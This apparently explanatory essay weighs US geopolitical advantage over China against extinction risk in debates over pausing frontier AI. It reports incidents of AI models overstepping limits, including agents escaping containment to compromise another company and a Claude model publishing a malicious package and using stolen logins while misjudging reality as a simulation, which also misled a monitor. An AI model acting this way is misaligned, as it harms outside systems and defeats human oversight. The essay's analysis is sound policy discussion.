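# Whether US geopolitical dominance should count against a pause on frontier AI development

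## What is being weighed: the pause proposals and the fear of losing to China

A pause on frontier artificial intelligence (AI) development would stop developers from making the most capable AI systems more capable, either for a set time or until developers and governments have met set conditions. Its supporters fear that companies will soon build systems that nobody can control, which could lead to human extinction. Senior US officials reply that China would not stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Many supporters of a pause would give human survival the same priority.

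### The systems and the danger

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the training of their successors. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in early 2023, was frontier AI then but no longer is. Developers train a model by running a long computation that uses data to set billions of numerical values, called weights. Running the finished model for users is a separate activity, called inference. The main pause proposals would stop the training of stronger models but let people keep using existing ones.

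Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking, but definitions differ on the exact threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, use the term in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, requires only that it outperform all humans at most of them. The lower the threshold, the sooner a ban on superintelligence would apply. President Donald Trump has added to the confusion by directing his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban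 AI Superintelligence*, Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States would encourage superintelligence, by which he meant AI in general.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to act as its developers and users intend. It is hard because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written line by line, and training can go wrong without anyone noticing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted the training data but was not the one the researchers intended.

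Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system has abilities that could undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause loss of control. That summer, however, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company, as Axios reported. The episode fell well short of loss of control as defined here, but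 it shifted the argument from hypothetical systems to existing ones.

Extinction is the worst outcome under discussion, but other catastrophes could also be permanent. AI systems might permanently take power from people while leaving some of them alive. A government might use AI to entrench its rule so firmly that no later generation could undo it. This would be a form of lock-in, in which a political order or set of values becomes almost impossible to change. Scher and colleagues, however, list extreme concentrations of power, built on mass surveillance and police-state oppression, among the disasters that humanity could probably survive, along with economic upheaval, war and engineered pandemics. This classification matters to the dispute over China because a regime that humanity survives could still be permanent.

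### Four proposals that people confuse

A unilateral pause would stop only American companies. Chinese companies would keep working until they caught up, and would then move ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that such a pause might delay progress at the frontier by around six months. They want a halt that could last decades, and conclude that it must cover all countries.

Under a mutual pause, each side stops on condition that the other does too. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement for one, in which the United States and China lead a coalition that halts training above a set scale, restricts research that would get round the limit, and monitors the specialised chips that frontier AI depends on. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has a different version called Plan A. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid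 a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each party to such a deal would have an incentive to advance in secret, so any deal depends on verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying.

It is unclear what the United States would lose in a mutual pause. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, neither country falls behind a rival that keeps advancing, and each keeps its share of strategic control. But computing power continues to grow while the models stand still, so a country that cheated could catch up to the most capable models in less time than before. The American lead, usually measured as the time a rival would need to match the most capable current systems, would therefore shrink even if both countries kept their word. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead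 among the drawbacks of their own agreement.

Pacing means slowing the rate at which frontier AI gains capability without halting it. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing does not mean halting training. By contrast, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express, in *The AI safety debate*, that the world needs "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium". The difference matters for competition with China, though headlines tend to describe both proposals as calls to slow down. A company that paces itself can stay ahead of a Chinese rival that does not, if its lead is long enough, but a company that stops will eventually fall behind.

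A permanent ban on superintelligence would outlaw one kind of system for good but could allow everything short of it, including a race to get as close as the law permits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, combines such a ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is harder to classify. Its signatories want a prohibition that could be lifted only once the work has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called this a global ban. Another, computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in Hardin's announcement that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in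 the usual sense".

*Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, is a comic dialogue about one of these confusions. A supporter proposes that the United States negotiate a verifiable and enforceable pause with China. The opponent answers that a unilateral pause would let China win. The supporter then suggests better objections: China might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat; the world might lose too many of AI's benefits; the economy might suffer if existing chatbots disappeared. The supporter also answers each one, saying for instance that each country could monitor the other's data centres and that inference could continue. The opponent ignores all of this and keeps repeating that pausing alone would be foolish. Near the end, the supporter quotes calls for an international halt from the activist group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and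 Krueger, and protests that almost nobody wants a unilateral one.

Alexander wrote both parts of the dialogue, so it isn't evidence of how common the mistake is, but there are real examples. According to Axios, Bessent's full argument was that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". That is a reason not to pause alone. As an objection to a mutual pause, it is a prediction that Beijing would refuse an offer, which needs separate support.

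The supporter's "almost nobody" is a little too strong. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until a new federal regulator is running, and Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, attaches no condition about China, although it also commits the United States to seek international agreements. Alexander's opponent also misses an objection that applies to a mutual pause. After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September 2026, Trump told reporters that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. For a government that values being ahead, the lead alone is a reason to reject even a deal it trusts China to keep, because the deal would stop a race it believes it is winning.

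### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The public dispute began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*), including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Concern about foreign rivals arose at once, and the institute replied in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing systems that may prove uncontrollable. Scher and colleagues later estimated that the whole American lead was about six months by the end of 2025, which weakens the institute's first claim. The letter did not lead to a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised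 it, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping. Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous ones.

By 2026 some leaders and employees of AI companies were calling for slower development. In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower progress within nine hours on 12 September. They endorsed pacing rather than a pause, and Amodei added that the US lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down. Republican leaders opposed even pacing.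 *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, from CBS News, quotes Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and reports a warning from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, that hurried regulation would lose the race to China. At the summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, but CBS News reported Trump saying then that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

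### The question

Whether the expected loss of US advantage should count against a pause, and how heavily, depends on both facts and values. The size of the loss depends on who else stops, for how long, and how far ahead the United States is to begin with. The value questions are what the advantage is good for and how much of it would be worth giving up for a given reduction in the chance of extinction or another permanent catastrophe. One can hold that the advantage carries no weight compared with survival, that it counts a little and should settle only close cases, or that it is important enough to rule out a pause. The answer may also change with the proposal, since a person who rejects a unilateral pause because of China can consistently accept a mutual one.

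Opponents of a pause often combine two objections. If American companies stop and Chinese companies build the same dangerous systems a few months later, the United States loses its lead, and the pause fails to make anyone much safer. The second objection applies even if it doesn't matter which country leads, so it has no bearing on how much dominance is worth. A pause would also have other drawbacks, such as delaying cures for diseases, which concerns Amodei deeply. But patients would suffer from that delay whichever country led, so this harm is separate from any loss of US dominance.

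## What US dominance in AI means and what it is good for

Dominance is a position in which one state is stronger than any rival and can usually get its way. The Trump administration opens its July 2025 AI Action Plan by announcing a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted in Asia Times. In the preamble, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", Computer Weekly reports. Neither phrase specifies what the United States would have to be best at.

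### Five kinds of dominance

Dominance in AI can mean at least five things. A country might have the most capable model, the most computing power (specialised chips and the data centres that house them), or the widest use of AI across its businesses and public services. Its armed forces might be able to defeat any rival's. Or it might have primacy, which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in *International Primacy* (1993) as being much more powerful than any other state by crude measures such as national output, the size of the armed forces and freedom from economic, political and geographic weak points.

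Officials often describe winning in terms of sales. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, wants most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and says "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reports that David Sacks, another Trump adviser, would count it as a win if American technology made up about 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years. CIO Dive reported him saying that if the Chinese company Huawei had 80 percent of the market instead, "that means we lost". A country could in principle pass this test by selling chips to foreign companies that then train a better model than any of its own.

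A country can have one kind of dominance without the others. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, as noting in late 2025 that American reasoning models were clearly more sophisticated than Chinese ones, but that Chinese developers had found customers abroad, including some American technology companies. Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. In an older example from Walt's *American Primacy* (2002), Soviet forces matched American ones in Europe during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union lacked primacy because it never came close to American naval and air power in the rest of the world.

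### Dominance and freedom from domination

A state suffers domination when it is subject to another state's will and has no effective means to resist. Avoiding domination is a more modest goal than achieving dominance. Dominance means being stronger than all other states, so only one state can have it at a time, while any number can be safe from domination. If the United States and China had equally capable AI and equally strong military forces, neither would be dominant or able to impose its will on the other.

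A country may not even need parity to be safe from domination. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of the United States'. James Fearon, a political scientist, points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that its nuclear weapons nonetheless make it quite secure against invasion. America's far larger arsenal has given Washington no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop developing its own.

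US policy mixes the two goals. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and promises to prevent other countries from achieving it. Parity would satisfy both commitments. But the administration also wants the United States to remain the strongest and richest country for decades, with military dominance for future generations, and insists that no adversary should be able to "hold America at risk". Taken literally, that last demand rules out parity with any nuclear power, since each side could then destroy the other's cities. Shifrinson (2020), an international relations scholar, found similar confusion in earlier calls for "competition" with China. Shifrinson argued that competition was not a strategy because it left the political objective unstated, and that its unacknowledged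 aim was primacy.

A government that cares only about avoiding domination could still want a lead as a margin for error. Parity is hard to recognise when a rival works in secret, and a rival that has caught up may soon pull ahead. Walt adds that miscalculation leads to war more easily when the balance of power is fairly even, because both sides can convince themselves that they would win. This is a good reason to want some lead, but only one large enough to cover the uncertainty.

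A lead large enough to reassure one side can also endanger the other. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would expect to lose nearly all its power, with the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" to describe what a foreign country's government would fear most, which is the United States using overwhelming AI power to threaten that country's survival. If that fear is justified, an American lead beyond some point would mean US domination of China.

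### What primacy is good for, and for whom

Soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, two leading political scientists debated whether primacy was worth having. Writing in the journal *International Security* in 1993, Jervis asked whether the United States needed to strive to keep its position. Nobody had thought the question worth asking before, because great powers had always struggled to be first. In Walt's summary, Jervis doubted the value of primacy because nuclear weapons limit how far great powers can threaten each other, and norms, institutions and democratic compromise now regulate relations between them, so being far ahead brings fewer benefits than it used to. Samuel Huntington replied in the same issue, in *Why international primacy matters* (1993), that most people would find the answer obvious but might have forgotten the reasons for it. Huntington considered American primacy "central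 to the welfare and security of America and the future of freedom".

Walt later set out the reasons. Primacy deters attacks, and it gave the United States the means to overthrow the Taliban after the attacks of September 2001. It also reduces rivalry between other states. No other power was strong enough to mount a challenge, and the roughly 200,000 American troops in Europe and Asia made countries there worry less about one another. That calm encouraged trade and investment. Primacy also brings influence, which Washington used, for example, to persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

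All of these are reasons to value primacy as a means. Walt comes closest to treating it as valuable in itself when he remarks that Americans are so used to being first that they might miss it as they would oxygen, but people miss oxygen because of what it does for them. The White House also treats strength mainly as a means. Its first aim is the survival and safety of the United States as an independent republic, and it argues for the strongest economy and military by saying that strength deters enemies. Some citizens may take pride in their country's rank. That is a real preference, but it gives people elsewhere no reason to share it, and few would defend it as worth a war or a catastrophe. If dominance is valuable as a means, it loses value wherever something else would bring the same benefits with less expense or risk.

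The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* (2020), a later statement of the sceptical view, holds that the United States can usually stay safe by cheaper means than primacy. It attributes American safety largely to wide oceans and weak neighbours, which protected the country before it was powerful. It argues that a serious geopolitical threat arose only through a freak event, the collapse of the French army in May 1940, and that the conditions that made such a threat possible have long since disappeared. Primacy is also expensive. The White House itself complains that previous governments let allies shift the cost of their defence onto Americans and overestimated what the country could afford.

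The two sides disagree about how peaceful the world would have been without American primacy. Great powers have not fought a major war since 1945, but American primacy, nuclear weapons and favourable geography were all present for most of that time, so it is hard to tell from the record which of them kept the peace.

The benefits are also uneven. US allies gain protection, and Walt observes that they resent American dominance but do not want US troops to leave. An ally without nuclear weapons has more to lose from American weakness than the United States does. The governments of Libya, Iraq and Serbia challenged Washington and suffered for it. For much of the rest of the world, the value of US dominance depends on whether it brings peace and trade.

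Those who think US dominance also sustains liberal institutions appeal to history. Brookings' *Why the World Needs America* argues that norms and economic systems rise and fall with the powers that support them, as Roman law and trade fell with Rome. Its nineteenth-century example supports primacy less well, because it attributes that period's security to both British control of the seas and a balance of power on the European continent. This suggests that liberal institutions may need strong defenders, but not necessarily a single state stronger than all the others.

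### Decisive strategic advantage

Jervis's case depends on nuclear weapons limiting what a stronger state can do. Some people expect superintelligence to remove that limit by giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2014, defines it as a level of advantage "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that the holder must be able to keep the position indefinitely.

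The argument that AI could provide this starts with AI systems becoming able to do most AI research. Each generation then helps to build a better one, perhaps faster each time. This process, known as an intelligence explosion, could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents do a crucial part of AI engineering. The leading country would then put huge numbers of AI workers onto science and industry, and convert the resulting wealth and technology into military power. It might also develop what the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls a "wonder weapon", able to break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

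*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the last step, in which the winner uses threats or force to shut down every other AI programme so that nobody can ever catch up. Amodei has described a hopeful version, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies turn superiority in AI into a lasting advantage. If an authoritarian state won instead, it could lock in a world order on its own terms.

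Each step is open to doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single advance would be decisive. If AI improves through thirty levels of capability, a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would need a very large gap, and gaps tend to close if each further advance takes more resources while followers can copy what has already worked. An intelligence explosion could overcome this tendency, at least for a while.

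Countries that are behind can also steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A government that copied a model's weights would have the model, though it would still need the chips and skills to use it. Wang compares AI to the atomic bomb, on which the United States could not keep a monopoly, and says Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. A country that could not catch up might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

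A country has a decisive advantage from AI only if it can control the AI. An intelligence explosion would make such an advantage most likely, but it would also make loss of control more likely because it would leave little time to test each new system. If people lost control, no country would have the advantage, not even the one that built the system.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, raise a different doubt about how quickly armies can use what laboratories invent. They compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that had uses almost everywhere but brought benefits slowly. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Most of the gains came after they reorganised to give each machine its own motor. For similar reasons, armed forces took decades to electrify.

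Russia's experience shows that an early breakthrough can bring little advantage. Its forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but the country had no leading electrical companies and too few trained engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg, early in the First World War, the Russian army had little signalling equipment and lacked the knowledge to encrypt its messages. German forces learned its marching orders and captured 100,000 men. To check whether general backwardness could explain this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which suggests that its weak electrical industry was a large part of the problem.

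If AI followed electricity's timetable, its greatest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That forecast rests on one historical case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and AI may spread faster because it can do some of the work of adapting factories and armies to use it. Their theory predicts that countries with many AI engineers and a broad industrial base will slowly gain a lasting advantage, so laggards may not catch up. The countries that gain this advantage might not be the ones with the best models.

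Fearon argues that even superintelligence probably could not end nuclear deterrence. To do so, it would have to allow either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and make choices at random so that no intelligence could predict them. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by another route. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Smugglers might also carry small nuclear devices across a border.

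Fearon concedes that AI could make a first strike more promising until the other side adapts, so the argument relies on rivals having time to respond. Even if the argument is right, nuclear weapons protect a country's most vital interests but do much less for territory that matters less to it, or for countries without nuclear weapons. Better AI targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. To prevent that, the United States and its partners need defences good enough to make the attack fail, which takes far less power than world domination.

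These doubts shouldn't be multiplied together as if they were independent. A superintelligence able to design a new kind of weapon might also protect its own weights and organise the factories, removing several obstacles at once. But if the doubts hold, losing the race becomes much less frightening. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the winner could not dominate all the other countries together, and they might catch up in time. The stakes would then resemble those Jervis and Huntington debated: influence, prosperity and the safety of allies.

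### Which lead, by how much and for how long

In *The Race to What?*, a September essay in a newsletter on education and AI, Bauschard (2026) responds to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world because projects linked to the Communist Party could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough AI to deter attack, but objects that Amodei does not explain how a lead in AI would produce military domination. Bauschard asks those who warn of a Chinese lead to be specific: "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?"

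It lists twelve possible leads, including benchmark scores, cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing, technical education and the ability to build AI into institutions. Different countries could hold different ones. A country with higher benchmark scores would still need to source minerals for its military drones, build and maintain them, and move them to the battlefield. The United States has the advantage in computing power. By the estimates that Bauschard cites, it has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources count them differently.

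For Bauschard, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. If China could launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could not detect or recover from, it would have a serious advantage however its models ranked. The relevant tests are whether a capability works reliably outside a benchmark, can be deployed at scale, defeats the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release.

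Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by claiming that AI will be powerful enough to escape human control while assuming that China's AI will remain an obedient tool of the state. This is not quite fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misalignment, and he predicts military domination only if they avoid it. Bauschard's demand for specifics is harder to answer, at least if progress is gradual. In an intelligence explosion, a lead in models might soon bring a lead in everything else, so a defender of Amodei's position would need to show that such an explosion is likely and that a small lead would be decisive.

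The same questions apply to what the United States would lose by pausing. A halt to training would directly affect only the first of the five kinds of dominance, having the best model. The United States would keep its data centres, alliances and engineers, and could go on finding new uses for existing models. In a unilateral pause of six months, it might therefore lose little more than a place in the model rankings. It would lose far more if, during those months, a Chinese developer built a system that could disable American defences before the United States could counter it.

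## The argument that human survival outweighs national advantage

Many supporters of a pause accept that the United States might lose some of its advantage, but still favor one. They argue that frontier AI development carries a real chance of causing human extinction and that a pause would lower that chance. In their view, the main downside of a pause would be some loss of national advantage, which is minor compared with extinction. Extinction would kill every American along with everyone else, so no national advantage would remain.

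Someone could accept all four premises and still reject a pause, because the premises don't specify how much a pause would reduce the chance of extinction, or how much it would increase the chance of the United States ending up at a rival's mercy.

### Absolute priority or expected value

On the strong version of the argument, survival has absolute priority, so no gain in national advantage could justify any increase in the chance of extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took this position when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would vaporise the Earth's atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

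Taken literally, this rule would forbid almost any risk, because nearly everything a government does makes extinction very slightly more or less likely. A government that followed the rule would have to surrender to a rival if doing so cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion. It would have to ban any research, trade or travel that made an extinction-level pandemic even slightly more likely, whatever people gained from it. The rule might not even favour a pause. If stopping development made a nuclear war that could wipe out humanity a little more likely, the total chance of extinction might rise, in which case the United States would have to continue development.

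Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, find a similar fault in a well-known argument from longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future matters a great deal. The argument is that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They want governments to do much more to prevent catastrophes, but they object that this argument "overshoots". Governments that followed it would impose extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk, and voters would never accept that.

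The more defensible version relies on expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Even if extinction is much worse than losing a lead in AI, a pause could still be the worse choice if it made extinction only slightly less likely and foreign domination much more likely. This version therefore needs evidence about how much a pause would change each probability.

### How likely extinction is

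The best-known evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15 percent) took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that respondents saw different versions of the question, some of which asked for the probability that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent in most versions and 10 percent in one. Scher and colleagues cite another result from that year, that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

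Little of the result seems to come from worried researchers being more likely to reply. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. A bigger limitation is that the questions combine extinction with disempowerment, which some people would survive. The figures are also only rough, because AI Impacts found in earlier surveys that researchers' answers on some topics depended on the wording.

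In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts a narrower question: how likely is AI to directly cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period? *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Most people might survive such a catastrophe, so the same experts would presumably give lower figures for extinction.

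Some researchers at AI companies are more worried. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave no number but doubted that any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. These researchers know the systems better than most survey respondents, but they may have chosen their jobs because they were already worried, which would make them a poor sample of expert opinion.

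There is also evidence from recent accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

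In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers then reran parts of the episode with stronger clues. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models coordinated, tried to conceal what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The behaviour falls short of an AI system trying to seize power, but the incidents show that a leading developer can release a model without knowing that it will behave this way, since Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning. One of the company's newer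 monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated, although other safeguards would have blocked the attack.

Sceptics can accept all this and still think extinction very unlikely. Loss of control would not cause extinction unless the system also killed people all over the world, and governments and companies would have many chances to intervene before then. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

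James Fearon also questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since it is assumed to be something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real danger. This is a fair answer to anyone reassured by the difficulty of conceiving of superintelligence, but that difficulty isn't evidence of danger either.

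Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports complaints that speculation about extinction distracts from present harms, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Experts do have many other worries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them over the following five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, attracted only 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 percent. But the question covered only the years to 2030, and an expert could think extinction unlikely by then but not unlikely this century.

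Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The incidents of 2026 have made it harder to be confident that there is no risk, but they provide no way to calculate its size. A few percent is a reasonable working figure, though informed estimates range from well below that to well above it.

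### What a pause would buy and what else it would cost

In the 2026 forecasts, an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, which gives some support to the premise that a pause would lower the risk. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained the difference by saying that rapid progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. But the forecasts don't directly estimate what a pause would achieve. If developers stopped for a year and then resumed at full speed, the world might face the same danger a year later. A pause would also achieve much less if rivals carried on.

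Whether a pause makes AI safer therefore depends on what researchers could do with the time. In Anthropic's assessment, researchers recreated one of the flawed cybersecurity exercises in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The researchers also found that adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning. These results suggest that safety work can make models behave better, and a pause would give researchers more time for it.

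But Anthropic made this progress while it continued to build new models, and the newer models were safer in these tests. An opponent of a pause could argue that researchers learn how to control powerful systems by building them. A supporter's best reply is that this works only while researchers can still recover from their mistakes. Anthropic draws a more moderate conclusion from the incidents and supports pacing development so that safety research can keep up.

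The premise that lost national advantage is the main drawback of a pause also needs qualification. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (Jones, 2025) describes a surprising result from Jones's earlier work, that people might rationally accept a fairly large risk of extinction to have AI if it would reduce deaths from other causes. A pause would delay those benefits.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the American deaths a pause could cause by delaying advanced AI. Shulman and Thornley estimate from population projections that about 6.5 percent of Americans alive today will die of ordinary causes over the next ten years. Suppose, far too generously, that without a pause AI would start preventing all of these deaths immediately. A one-year pause would then lead to the deaths of about 0.65 percent of Americans, and a ten-year pause about 6.5 percent. If either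 pause cut the chance of extinction by three percentage points, the one-year pause would save American lives on average, while the ten-year pause would lose them. With more realistic assumptions about medicine, the ten-year pause might also save lives on average. Still, it is easier to treat lost national advantage as the main drawback of a pause when the pause is short. The calculation also counts only people alive now, so anyone who cares about future generations would give extinction more weight.

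### Weighing extinction against domination

With these other costs set aside, the comparison comes down to two changes in probability and one judgement of value. Let k stand for how bad domination by a rival would be compared with extinction. If k is 0, domination doesn't matter at all. If k is 1, it is as bad as extinction. A pause is then better if

fall in the probability of extinction > k × rise in the probability of domination.

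Suppose that a pause would cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 7 percent but raise the chance of domination by a rival state from 5 to 20 percent. Extinction becomes 3 percentage points less likely and domination 15 points more likely, so the pause is better only if domination is less than a fifth as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks domination is a tenth as bad should support this pause, and someone who thinks it is half as bad should oppose it, though both might agree that extinction is much worse. Supporters of a pause therefore need to show both that survival matters more than national advantage and that the pause would reduce the risk of extinction by enough to outweigh the added risk of domination.

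The strong version of the argument in effect sets k at zero. Some models of how states behave come close to the opposite extreme. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race to superintelligence, describe how a state that puts its own survival first might reason about one. In their example, the United States is on the verge of being able to build superintelligence. It believes that building it carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead and that this will end in either loss of control or decisive Chinese military superiority. The state counts these two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds superintelligence because doing so carries the lower risk of disaster.

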